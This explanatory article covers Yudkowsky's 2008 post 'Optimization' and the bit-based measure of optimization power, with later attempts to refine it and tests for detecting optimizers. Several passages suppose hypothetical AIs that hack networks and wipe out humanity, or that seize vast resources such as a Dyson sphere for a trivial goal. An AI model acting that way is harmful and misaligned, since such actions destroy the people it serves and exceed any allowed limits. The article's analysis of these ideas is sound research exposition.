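# Yudkowsky's "Optimization": measuring minds by how small a target they hit

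## What the 2008 post says and why it was written

"Optimization process" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for anything that reliably brings about outcomes ranking high in some order of preference, when nearly all possible outcomes rank lower. Examples include a chess player and natural selection, which has no mind. Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a way to describe minds by what they do to the world rather than by what they are made of or what goes on inside them. Yudkowsky (2008) summarized the idea in *Optimization*, posted on 13 September on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which he and the economist Robin Hanson both contributed.

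The post is short and consists of one main example, a rule for measuring, and eleven loosely connected remarks. Yudkowsky explains in the opening lines that he was about to publish more on AI and expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence". His answer would rest on optimization, so he set that out first.

### The Toyota Corolla

A Toyota Corolla consists of very roughly 10^29 atoms. The set of all possible arrangements of those atoms is the *outcome space*, which contains every outcome, design or plan that counts as possible. Only a tiny fraction of the arrangements are cars. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagined drawing one arrangement at random every Planck interval (about 10^-43 seconds) and estimated that it would take many times the age of the universe to get a wheeled wagon, let alone an engine.

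The pattern repeats within the tiny part of the space that holds vehicles. Someone who takes the air conditioner apart and puts the pieces back in a random order will almost always end up with a worse car, one whose air conditioner doesn't work. "Worse" presupposes a *preference ordering*, which ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying how much better one is than another. The *target region* is the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. For the Corolla, this includes the Corolla itself, its equals, and every better vehicle that the same atoms could form.

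The ranking depends on whose preferences it reflects. For the Corolla, those are the preferences of people who want to travel. A scrap dealer who cares only about the weight of the metal would rank a jumbled heap of its parts equal to the finished car, so by that ranking Toyota's designers achieved nothing.

Yudkowsky called the Corolla "optimized" but not "optimal", since some arrangements of its atoms would be faster, safer or more economical cars and so rank above it. It still counts as optimized because the target region, which includes those better cars, is a minute share of the outcome space, and the designers had to land inside it. Yudkowsky also counted the Hillman Minx, a modest British family car, as optimized, and pointed out that sawing boards into random shapes and nailing them together by coin flips will not even produce a wooden wagon.

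Choosing a move in chess has the same three ingredients as designing a car. The rules allow many moves and continuations, the player ranks them by where they lead, and only a few of them win, though more do if the player is a queen ahead. The outcome space consists of arrangements of matter in design, and of courses of action and the futures that follow from them in planning. Both tasks require finding a small region of a large space, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small that region is in bits.

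"Improbable" here means unlikely to result from a random draw from the outcome space. A Corolla is improbable in this sense, even though a Toyota plant produces them routinely. Three months earlier, in the essay now called *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky had explicitly said that results that would be wildly unlikely under random selection become likely when there is an optimization process.

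Yudkowsky also had a reason for preferring "optimization process" to "optimizer". In the comments on the September post, a reader remarked that a person with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might manage to build a motor vehicle, while the same person on a desert island could build only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. This raises the question of how much of the result is the person's own doing. Yudkowsky replied that he spoke of processes for this reason, because a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. The answer is sensible, but a process that includes the history of science has no obvious boundary, so anyone comparing the power of two processes must first decide what each one includes.

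### The creationists' argument

When Yudkowsky explained this to general audiences, someone usually objected that creationists argue the same way. Creationists say that shaking a box of atoms won't produce a rabbit, so somebody must have designed the rabbit.

Yudkowsky agreed with the creationists that shaking the box will not make a rabbit. Their mistake is to consider only blind chance and a designer, and to leave out natural selection. Mutations occur by chance, but organisms with useful ones leave more descendants, so useful mutations tend to persist. Later mutations then arise in a population that has already kept the earlier improvements, and over a few billion years the improvements add up to a rabbit.

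Coin tosses show how much it matters to keep partial successes. Someone who throws a hundred coins together until all of them come up heads will need about 10^30 throws on average. Someone who leaves the heads lying and rethrows only the tails needs about eight rounds, even though the coins still fall at random. The analogy makes evolution look more purposeful than it is, since the thrower knows from the start that heads are wanted, whereas natural selection has no plan and its "preference" for efficient replicators is only implicit in what survives. But it shows why we can't infer the odds for a process that retains its gains from the odds against a single random draw.

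A small target region is therefore evidence that some optimization process has been at work, but it doesn't show which one. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky described natural selection, the first optimization process, as an accident that "basically just started happening one day" in a tidal pool, with no optimizer behind it. He thought a process that began this way should be expected to be clumsy. By his account, natural selection takes hundreds of generations to do anything at all and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

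### What the notion was for

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, and he found that the word "intelligence" distracted people from this concern. People would object that a machine is only mechanical and so not really intelligent. In *Optimization* he replied that if a program outputs a sequence of actions that breaks into computer networks, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity, then everyone is dead, whatever we call the program. Conversely, a system that can barely steer the future toward outcomes it ranks highly will do little harm or good, however intelligent it seems. He concluded that the notion of a powerful optimization process is necessary and sufficient for discussing AI of this kind.

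"Sufficient" is too strong, because a process can be a powerful optimizer without being dangerous. LessWrong, the site that took over the Overcoming Bias posts, held a second round of discussion in 2012. In the thread *Seq Rerun Optimization*, a reader brought up a refrigeration plant big enough to cool Antarctica. The plant would be an enormously powerful optimizer if measured by the number of physical states it rules out, yet nobody would fear it. The reader suspected Yudkowsky of assuming, without saying so, that powerful optimizers are also intelligent problem-solvers, but allowed that the notion had at least partly succeeded as a replacement for a word that non-experts argue about. That seems fair. The argument does answer the objection that a machine is "not really intelligent", which is an objection about words. Explaining why some powerful processes are dangerous and a refrigerator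 is not requires something more, and the obvious candidate is breadth, since the refrigerator does only one thing. Yudkowsky's June essay had already contrasted beavers and bees, which can each build one kind of structure, with humans, who can build nearly anything, but he did not make breadth part of the measure in September.

Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that some possible minds will steer the future into regions that are not good. People use the word "good" both for things they value for their own sake (terminal values) and for things they value as means to something else (instrumental values). This makes it easy to slide from "good at getting what it wants" to "wants what is good". The definition doesn't support that step, even for powerful optimizers, because it requires a process to reach outcomes high in *some* preference ordering but doesn't restrict what the ordering contains.

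One commenter, Roko, doubted that the framework suits the case Yudkowsky cared about most, the creation of a machine superintelligence. A carmaker has concepts for everything that matters in a finished car, but the people who create a superintelligence have no such concepts for the world that comes after it, just as a three-year-old cannot state an adult's love of mathematical elegance. If optimization always works over a known set of outcomes, it leaves out the discovery of things worth wanting that nobody could previously describe. Yudkowsky answered that people who drill for geothermal heat to light their homes are steering toward the same region as the candle-makers did, through parts of nature that the candle-makers never suspected. This reply covers new means to old ends but barely addresses new ends, though he conceded that an optimizer might have to restate its terminal values when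 its picture of the world changes. Anyone who applies the definition has to choose an outcome space first, which is a substantial assumption for the far future.

### Where the idea came from

Before Yudkowsky's 2008 post, the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, had defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. They believed that programs needed large stocks of knowledge about particular subjects, and their definition supported that belief, because knowledge lets a program quickly find a good answer in a space that an onlooker would think hopeless. The definition closely resembles Yudkowsky's idea of hitting a small target, though his post does not cite them. It also includes speed, which his measure of optimization power leaves out. He brought speed back,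 as economy of resources, only when he defined intelligence.

Yudkowsky had once seen this differently. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In a mailing-list message headed "Re: Deep Blue - white paper", Yudkowsky (1999) credited the machine with some innovations in search but attributed its victory to brute force. He wrote that Deep Blue's feat "cannot be compared to cognition" and called the machine an autonomic process that happened to play chess. By September 2008 he was telling a commenter that Deep Blue was a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the first is about cognition and the second is about results, but his focus had shifted from cognition to results.

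He described the change in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an autobiographical post of 25 September 2008. Around 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites, because natural selection works by blind trial in the real world and intelligence uses mental simulation to look ahead. He was then working on a science-fiction story whose central device was a physical effect that worked backward through time and constrained what could happen. If C had to occur, then so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The device was neither a mind nor an evolving population, so it forced him to ask what it had in common with intelligence and natural selection. His answer was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

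Many AI researchers described such a process as one that achieves goals. Yudkowsky cited Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which by his count contained 71 definitions, many of them about solving problems or achieving goals. He avoided this language because he thought it led people to imagine a person. If an agent *wants* something, it is natural to wonder whether it might judge its goal unwise, or realize that its programmers had meant something else. Those questions don't apply to the device in the story, which only makes some outcomes happen and contains nothing that could have second thoughts.

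The confusion over "good" also affected Yudkowsky's own work. He later concluded that an AI design he drew up in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. The machine would have accumulated means without any ends for them to serve.

The story is a recollection, and Yudkowsky warned that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One reader did not see why the insight was a big deal, and guessed that this was because they had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. It may well have been familiar to someone with that training, whereas Yudkowsky had arrived at it through human psychology.

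### The order of the posts

Yudkowsky published an earlier essay, "Optimization and the Singularity", on 23 June 2008, the date recorded in *Seq Rerun Optimization and the Singularity*. He later replaced "Singularity" in the title with "Intelligence Explosion". The essay already includes the jumbled car and the small targets in a large search space, but uses them to support a forecast. He argued that the things that do the optimizing, natural selection and the human brain, had so far stayed almost unchanged while their products improved. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would change that, so past rates of progress are a poor guide to what would follow. The September post presents the concept without the forecast.

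In the September post, Yudkowsky said he would return to the whole topic in a later series of posts. He began that series about six weeks later, in the last week of October, and then posted on the subject almost daily. According to the list of posts in LessWrong's *2008 Articles/Summaries*, in between he mainly wrote a series on his own past errors, which includes *My Naturalistic Awakening*, and another on ethics.

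| Date (2008) | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Optimization and the Singularity | Small targets in a large search space; why self-improving AI would break with the past |
| 13 September | Optimization | The concept by itself, with a proposed measure |
| 25 September | My Naturalistic Awakening | How Yudkowsky came to the concept |
| 24 October | Expected Creative Surprises | Why a clever agent's actions are hard to predict and their results easier |
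| 25 October | Belief in Intelligence | What someone predicts who believes an agent is intelligent |
| 26 October | Aiming at the Target | Planning as steering toward preferred futures |
| 27 October | Measuring Optimization Power | The measure, worked out further |
| 28 October | Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization | The definition of intelligence |
| 29 and 30 October | Economic Definition of Intelligence?; Intelligence in Economics | Whether economics can supply a general measure |

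Many later readers know Yudkowsky's blog through *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 ebook that collects 333 of his essays, edited and rearranged. Its contents list includes the June essay under its new title, "Belief in Intelligence" and "My Naturalistic Awakening", but not the September post, "Measuring Optimization Power" or "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization". Someone who reads only the book therefore learns about small targets and the large search space, but not the measure and definition that the omitted posts base on them. The omission was discussed before publication. "Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook", a planning page from 2013, lists "Optimization" among the frequently linked posts missing from the draft contents, with three links to it from posts already chosen. One commenter, who had just read most of Yudkowsky's posts in three days, advised keeping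 it out because those links were passing mentions.

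## How to calculate optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky described the calculation briefly in *Optimization* and more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He assumed that we know what the process prefers. Inferring its preferences from its behavior is a separate problem.

1. Choose the outcome space.
2. Put a *measure* on it, which is a rule that gives each part of the space a size. In a finite space this can be a simple count.
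3. Rank the outcomes by the preferences of the process.
4. Add up the sizes of all outcomes in the target region, including the one achieved.
5. Divide by the size of the whole space.
6. Take the base-2 logarithm of one over the result.

As a formula, the optimization power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂(size of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ size of all outcomes)

Each bit of optimization power halves the target region's share of the space of outcomes. Suppose there are eight outcomes and no ties. The best one scores 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is that good. The second best scores 2, because two in eight are at least that good. The next five score 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42 and 0.19 bits. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least that good.

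A process that scores 20 bits has hit a target that takes up one part in 1,048,576 of the space. Someone who draws outcomes at random needs 1,048,576 draws on average to do as well, and twice as many to reach 21 bits.

Ties make the target region larger. Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, used three coin flips as an example in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). If more heads are better and their order doesn't matter, three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences contain at least two heads.

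The formula depends only on the result, so a result reached by luck also gets a score. A random pick from the eight outcomes averages about 1.09 bits, the mean of the eight scores above. In a continuous space, the best of 1,024 random draws averages about 10.8 bits. A single random draw, though, reaches 10 bits or more only about once in 1,024 attempts.

### Choosing the baseline

The result depends most on the choice of measure. A plain count treats all outcomes as equally likely. The main alternative, the *default distribution*, gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization took place. Yudkowsky wrote as if the two were the same, referring both to "a random selection from the space" and to the event's improbability "in the absence of optimization". In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2023) preferred the default distribution even for finite spaces,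 because it gives the score a clear meaning. A score of 2 bits means that the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

The two baselines can give very different scores. One commenter on that post imagined an agent that wants the laws of physics to stay unbroken, in an outcome space that also includes a huge number of ways to break them. A plain count of outcomes gives the agent a very high score, but measuring against the default distribution gives it zero, since the laws would have held anyway.

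The default distribution can also raise a score. MacDermott and colleagues' example, given in the comments, is a room-tidying robot. The room ends up either tidy or untidy, so simply counting outcomes gives the robot 1 bit for tidying it. But if the room has only a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits.

Another commenter thought that even this missed something about difficulty. The commenter imagined two equally easy buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco, and objected that the first scores vastly more. That is true if the default is that nobody presses either button, but if the default is a random press, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco 0. The commenter also pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A default distribution can reflect this by making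 tacos less likely in the desert, but whoever sets those probabilities must already know how hard tacos are to get in each place. The commenter considered this nearly the whole problem, which seems right.

"In the absence of optimization" is also vague. Altair asked in 2012 whether we should imagine that the optimizer's matter is gone or that it is there but idle. Either is easy enough to imagine for an AI in a box, but not for natural selection. A reader proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. Altair answered that noise can be very destructive. Random signals to a car's controls make it lurch into things, while a car with no driver stays parked, so staying parked would count as optimization against a baseline of noise.

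MacDermott and colleagues instead suggested setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and comparing the results. This experiment works well for robots but not for natural selection, because nobody can rerun the history of life without it.

The score also depends on the size of the space. Suppose a program that prefers to print the smallest possible whole number prints 0. If it can print numbers of up to ten digits, this scores about 33 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, the score is about 66 bits, although the task is no harder. Some infinite spaces pose a further problem. Someone who wants to name the largest possible whole number, and names a million, has beaten only finitely many of the infinite alternatives. No measure gives every whole number the same weight and has a finite total, so the score depends on some other weighting.

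A small target can also be easy to find. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighboring digits may be equal. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce one. In the other, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once. It would be the harder task for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed.

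Yudkowsky thought that people usually measure achievements against what is obvious to them, and that this explained why many said AI had made no progress. They gave machines no credit for solutions that any person would find without effort. How impressive an achievement seems therefore depends on facts about people, and he wanted a more basic quantity. Given his reply, the formula still measures how small a target is, but the score is a poor guide to how much skill the task took. Shane Legg's related objection about easy searches led to the question of resources, which belongs with the definition of intelligence.

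### Scoring a plan, and scoring repeated successes

Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 16,777,216 scores 24 bits by outcome. Buying the ticket was still a bad plan if it cost more than it was worth on average. Yudkowsky proposed judging the plan by the share of all possible plans that have at least as much expected utility.

This requires a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes to show how much better one is than another. A ranking isn't enough, because it doesn't determine whether the second-best outcome for certain is preferable to an even chance of the best or the worst. It also requires probabilities, which come from the observer. If the mind being judged understands the world better than the observer does, its plans will look worse than they are and the observer will underestimate it. Yudkowsky wrote in *Optimization* that the main sign of this would be the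 mind's plans consistently turning out better than the observer expected.

Repeating a task also raises the score. A robot that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions, only one of which is best, scores 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, it scores 6 bits, because only one of the 64 possible combined results is best. A commenter found it odd that a robot should become more powerful by doing the same thing again. They suggested calling the total the optimization pressure exerted, and measuring the robot's power by its average score per run, over the results it tends to produce.

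The scores add up exactly here only because the robot got the best result both times. Suppose the eight positions are worth 0 to 7 points and the robot gets the second best twice, for a total of 12 points. Each run on its own scores 2 bits. But six of the 64 joint results total 12 points or more, including a 7 with a 5, so the two runs together score about 3.4 bits rather than 4.

The term "optimization power" has no settled meaning. Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, uses it for optimization per unit of time, which is closer to what an engineer means by power.

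### The link to entropy

Yudkowsky read the score as a kind of negative entropy. Entropy roughly measures how many states a system might be in, and under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls. Forcing a system into fewer states must therefore add at least as much entropy elsewhere as it removes.

Yudkowsky's example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty, but under the second law of thermodynamics, one bit of entropy must then appear elsewhere, perhaps as a single photon of waste heat. Total entropy has not fallen, but people care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so the world has become more orderly relative to their preferences. Because the disorder has to go somewhere that people don't care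 about, Yudkowsky concluded that optimization is possible only because preferences divide the world into things that matter and things that don't.

The comparison explains how optimization can coexist with the second law, but the score doesn't behave like entropy in general. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tested this in June 2012 with eight equally likely outcomes. Suppose a system has an even chance of reaching the best outcome, worth 3 bits, or the fourth best, worth 1 bit. If optimization power behaved like entropy, the system would score the average, 2 bits, plus 1 bit for the uncertainty about which outcome occurs. That total of 3 bits is the same as for reaching the best outcome with certainty, which is absurd because uncertainty shouldn't add optimization power.

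### What the score leaves out

Saving the world with the switch scores 1 bit, the same as getting heads on a coin flip when heads is preferred. The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the stakes don't affect the score.

The formula also doesn't count effort spent on making an outcome more certain. A commenter on the same post described an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin doesn't land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the whole output of a star, to power a search for any sign that it was tricked and the coin still exists. By the formula, this alarming AI has exerted slightly less than 1 bit, because "not heads" already made up slightly more than half of the possibilities. Scoring the plan rather than the outcome gives a more sensible result, since very few plans make heads so unlikely,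 but it requires all the extra information needed to score plans.

It is also possible to overestimate optimization power. A person who is perfectly happy watching television at home has reached the top of their own preference ranking, so a plain count of possible worlds gives them an enormous score.

### Attempts to build a better measure

A few weeks earlier, Armstrong (2012) had asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what "a million random tries" meant. He also objected that the score shows how hard a solution is to find at random, but not how good it is. He argued that we need not fear an AI whose solution scores ten thousand bits more than the human one but is only slightly better. A commenter replied that the improvement is small because the problem leaves little room for a better solution, and that the measure rightly separates difficulty from quality. The reply is fair, but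 anyone worried about what an AI might do will want to know both how hard its solution is to find and how good it is.

Armstrong then looked for a way to extend the score to uncertain results. Averaging the scores of the possible outcomes doesn't work, because it ignores how much more one outcome is worth than another. With eight outcomes, an even chance of the best and the fourth best would score 2 bits, the same as the second best for certain. But the gamble is far better than the second best if the best outcome is worth ten trillion points and the others a few points each, and far worse if the second best is worth nearly ten trillion as well. Counting every gamble as an outcome in its own right doesn't work either, because the best outcome then becomes a single point in a continuous space and scores infinitely many bits.

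In November 2012 Altair tried replacing the ranking with expected utility. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, and constant optimization power to produce exponential growth. He therefore divided the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. But utility has no natural zero. Raising expected utility from 100 to 110 in one step scores 0.1. Adding 900 to every utility changes no preference, yet the same improvement now scores 0.01. Altair suspected that utility might have a natural zero, at the point where a process has no resources and can do nothing.

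In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) instead treated optimization as shortening the description of the world. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that some model of the world considers likely, much as Morse code uses one symbol for the common letter E and four for the rare Q. Suppose the model says there is probably a house on the lot. A pile of lumber then needs a long description and a finished house a short one, so the builders shorten the description of the world. Wentworth proved that minimizing expected description length is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. For any utility function over a finite set of states, there is a model in which a state's probability grows exponentially with its utility, so each extra unit of utility saves a fixed number of bits.

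MacDermott and colleagues accepted the equivalence but thought it made the bits useless as a measure, because doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing the preferences.

Their own first attempt kept Yudkowsky's formula but weighted each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one. The score then doesn't depend on where zero lies or how large the units are. However, it changes if someone adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring. With eight equally likely outcomes worth 0 to 7, the best scores 2 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 raises this to almost 3, the score under Yudkowsky's original formula, because the differences between the real outcomes become negligible beside their distance from the impossible one. They wrote that such an addition could instead push the score as low as one likes, which is incorrect. They were still right to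 give up the formula, since an outcome that can't happen shouldn't affect the score.

### Why the conditions conflict

In August 2023 the group compared the default distribution with the distribution that an action produces, and listed six precise conditions that a good measure should meet.

| Condition | Yudkowsky | Weighted version | Altair | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | no | no | yes | yes |
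| Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The score is zero if expected utility stays the same | no | no | yes | yes |
| More expected utility always means a higher score | no | no | yes | yes |
| A gamble scores the average of its possible results, weighted by probability | yes | yes | yes | no |

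Yudkowsky's measure fails the fifth condition when, for example, three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even chance of the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

They added an informal seventh condition that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", which includes revealing something that expected utility doesn't. This conflicts with two conditions in the table. The last condition requires the score to come from attaching a number to each outcome and averaging, and the fifth requires those averages to rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved in the 1940s that two sets of numbers can rank all gambles alike only if they differ only in their zero and their unit. The numbers are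 therefore the utilities on another scale, and the measure is equivalent to expected utility.

So the six precise conditions are compatible, but only a measure that seems to add nothing satisfies them all. The group called this only moderately strong evidence that no interesting measure meets all six, because "interesting" has no mathematical definition and a clever choice of unit might still be useful.

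The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up averaging. His proposal begins with "disturbance", which is how far an action shifts the probabilities from the default, whether or not the shift helps. The group measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. An agent that changes the world drastically for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the small disturbance that would have sufficed. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore what was lost.

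This handles the coin-hating AI well. If heads has a default chance of one half, reducing it to 1% scores about 2.3 bits and reducing it to one in a million scores about 9, with no upper limit. However, KL divergence gives different values depending on which distribution comes first, and in the reverse order the AI could never score more than 1 bit. Having no upper limit also means that complete certainty about even a trivial coin scores infinitely many bits. The stakes still don't matter when there are only two outcomes, because multiplying the utilities doesn't change the score.

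### Related measures since 2023

Engineers who train language models face a similar trade-off between better results and distance from a baseline. In "best-of-n" sampling, a model writes n answers and a scoring program selects the best. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model's ordinary answers is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. For 1,024 answers, this limit is about 8.6 bits. The 10.8 bits for the best of 1,024 draws describes how high the winner ranks on average, while the 8.6 bits limits how far selection shifts the whole distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes an adjustable version that comes close to the best possible reward for a given divergence. This is nearly Garrabrant's question, but with the KL divergence in the reverse order.

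Some recent theory treats the strength of optimization as a parameter to be set instead of calculating it from results. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), "optimization pressure" controls how far an agent may depart from choosing its policy at random. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a number k that is zero when the default distribution stays unchanged and grows as probability concentrates on states the agent values. The paper needs an extra condition to exclude optimizers that make nearly every outcome worthless but still raise expected utility through a tiny chance of something immensely valuable.

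All these measures depend on what the agent wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) builds on a measure of power by Heitzig and Potham that takes a set of possible goals and combines the probabilities that the agent would attain each one if it tried. By this measure, the contented television viewer is not very powerful, but the coin-hating AI is, because a Dyson sphere is useful for almost any goal.

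## How to tell whether a system is optimizing, and for what

An observer can use the formula for optimization power only if they already know what the process prefers. Toyota's designers can state their preferences, but an observer has to infer those of natural selection or an abandoned alien machine. Yudkowsky's posts of September and October 2008 give a test for such cases, scattered over several remarks. The observer asks whether the outcome of the process is easier to predict than the path to it. If so, the observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the process prefers and how powerful it is, then tries to predict the rest of the evidence. The observer must also check that no simpler mechanical account predicts it equally well.

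### A predictable end and an unpredictable path

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city where a local friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict which way the friend will go at the next intersection, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a different route. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

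People can also predict an outcome without tracing the steps when a process follows a simple rule. If a coin starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute, we know it will show heads after a hundred minutes. But we can also use the rule to work out which face will show after 37 minutes, whereas Yudkowsky's knowledge of his friend doesn't help him predict which way the friend will turn next.

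Chess works like the drive to the airport. An opponent of Deep Blue can predict the machine's win far more easily than the exact final position. By contrast, you normally can't predict where the balls will stop after a billiard shot without following every collision. Yudkowsky also compared Kasparov with "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur would guess the same next move for both, so believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only the predicted result.

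A system can, however, take an unpredictable path to a predictable end without optimizing. Nobody can foresee how a pinball will bounce, but it will almost certainly end up in the drain. Readers who discussed this example pointed out that someone who knows the odds of each bounce can work out that the ball will drain. But an amateur who assigns odds to each of Kasparov's moves can't work out from them that he will win, unless the amateur also knows that he is trying to.

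The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system from its supposed goals instead of its parts. Yudkowsky adopted the term, and the rest of his test is about when the stance is useful.

### Inferring preferences and power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips was not exactly what some mind wanted. He answered with the Minimum Message Length rule, a version of Occam's razor that favors the theory with the shortest total message, counting both the theory and the details it leaves unexplained.

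Reporting the results of 30 fair coin flips takes 30 bits. Explaining them by saying that a mind wanted that exact string doesn't shorten the description. We would no longer need to report the flips separately, but we would have to specify the string the mind wanted, which takes the same 30 bits, plus a few more to mention the mind.

A driver whose destination is unknown is a better case. Suppose each trip could end in any of 1,024 equally likely places, so reporting where it ended takes 10 bits. Reporting the endpoints of twenty trips from different starting points then takes 200 bits. If they all end at the airport, an observer can instead name the airport once, in 10 bits, and use perhaps another 20 to say that a reliable driver is heading there, for a total of 30 bits.

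The number of bits saved also depends on the driver's power to reach the airport. If only 15 of the 20 trips get there, the observer needs about 16 more bits to mark which ones missed and 50 to report where those five ended. The total is then about 96 bits, still less than half of the plain report. If the driver hardly ever arrived, the theory would take more bits to state than it saved.

Yudkowsky compared inferring an optimizer to a business transaction. The observer uses some evidence to establish that there is an optimizer at all, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power. If the resulting theory explains more of the remaining evidence than was used to arrive at it, the observer has made an "epistemic profit".

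### Ruling out a simpler account

Suppose the same string of 30 flips comes up ten times in a row. Reporting every flip takes 300 bits, and naming the string only once shortens the report by about 270 bits. But "the coin always does this" shortens it just as much as "a mind wants this", and doesn't require a mind. Yudkowsky made the same point about a coin that always lands heads, since we can describe its behavior without saying it wants to land that way.

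Yudkowsky thought that a goal is the better explanation of a system when disturbing the system spoils our predictions of its steps but not our prediction of a narrow final outcome. If someone swaps the coin, changes hands and knocks it in mid-air, and the same 30 results still appear, a rule about that coin no longer explains them. Likewise, a list of the friend's turns becomes useless at the first closed road, but we can still use the goal to predict arrival. The rule "this car always ends up at the airport" would also still hold, but it now describes an end that the car reaches by whatever path is open, which is very nearly what Yudkowsky meant by optimization.

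### Unknown purposes and circular preferences

An observer can sometimes detect optimization without knowing its ultimate goal. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space, with large currents running through cables that turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors. An engineer can recognize that the cables are extremely good at carrying electricity from where it is generated to where it is used, without knowing what it is used for. This inference relies on *convergent instrumental values*, which are things that help with many different goals.

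The cable is evidence of a process that designed it, but it need not be optimizing anything itself. One commenter said it is hard to tell from behavior whether someone pursues a thing for its own sake or because it is useful at the moment. The alien cable shows only that somebody had a use for efficient transmission, so it supports few predictions about what the aliens would do with more power.

A system's behavior can't be read as optimization if its apparent preferences run in a circle. In evolution, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. Each step looks like an improvement, but the population ends up where it started. No ranking fits, because each variant would have to rank above itself, and without a ranking there is no target region to measure. Yudkowsky therefore held that such a system is not optimizing as it cycles, unless the states along the way are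 valuable in themselves.

Choices that look circular can come from consistent preferences. One commenter described a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours. The prisoner chooses differently each time only because someone who has just eaten has less use for more food. Another commenter suggested asking whether going around the circle leaves the chooser worse off than staying put. That check is sensible, but it requires some independent idea of what "worse off" means for the chooser.

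### Does every system optimize something?

Robin Hanson objected in the comments on the September post that we can explain any behavior as optimizing some preference unless we first narrow down the possible preferences. For example, we could say that a stone prefers to lie still and is very good at it. Hanson added that this did not seem to be much of a problem in practice, which he found interesting.

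Yudkowsky replied that we should believe in an optimizer when naming its preferences shortens the message needed to describe what we observe. Those preferences must make some future outcomes more surprising than others. He thought we need to assume very little beforehand, even about aliens or evolution. It is enough to expect preferences to last longer than it takes to observe the optimizer several times, as they do in most things we usefully call optimizers. Optimizers of the same kind, such as humans, also tend to want similar things.

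The reply works well for repeated behavior, since an observer who invents a preference to fit Monday's events will usually predict Tuesday's wrongly. It is weaker for a single result, such as one alien cable. The finder has no series of outcomes to predict and has to rely on a ranking that was easy to state before the discovery, such as "carries current with little loss". Another commenter warned that we base our sense of what intelligent beings would want largely on what we want ourselves. Dovetail lists Hanson's problem as a difficult case in *Defining optimization*. The group doesn't consider it a serious threat, but thinks a good definition has to deal with it explicitly.

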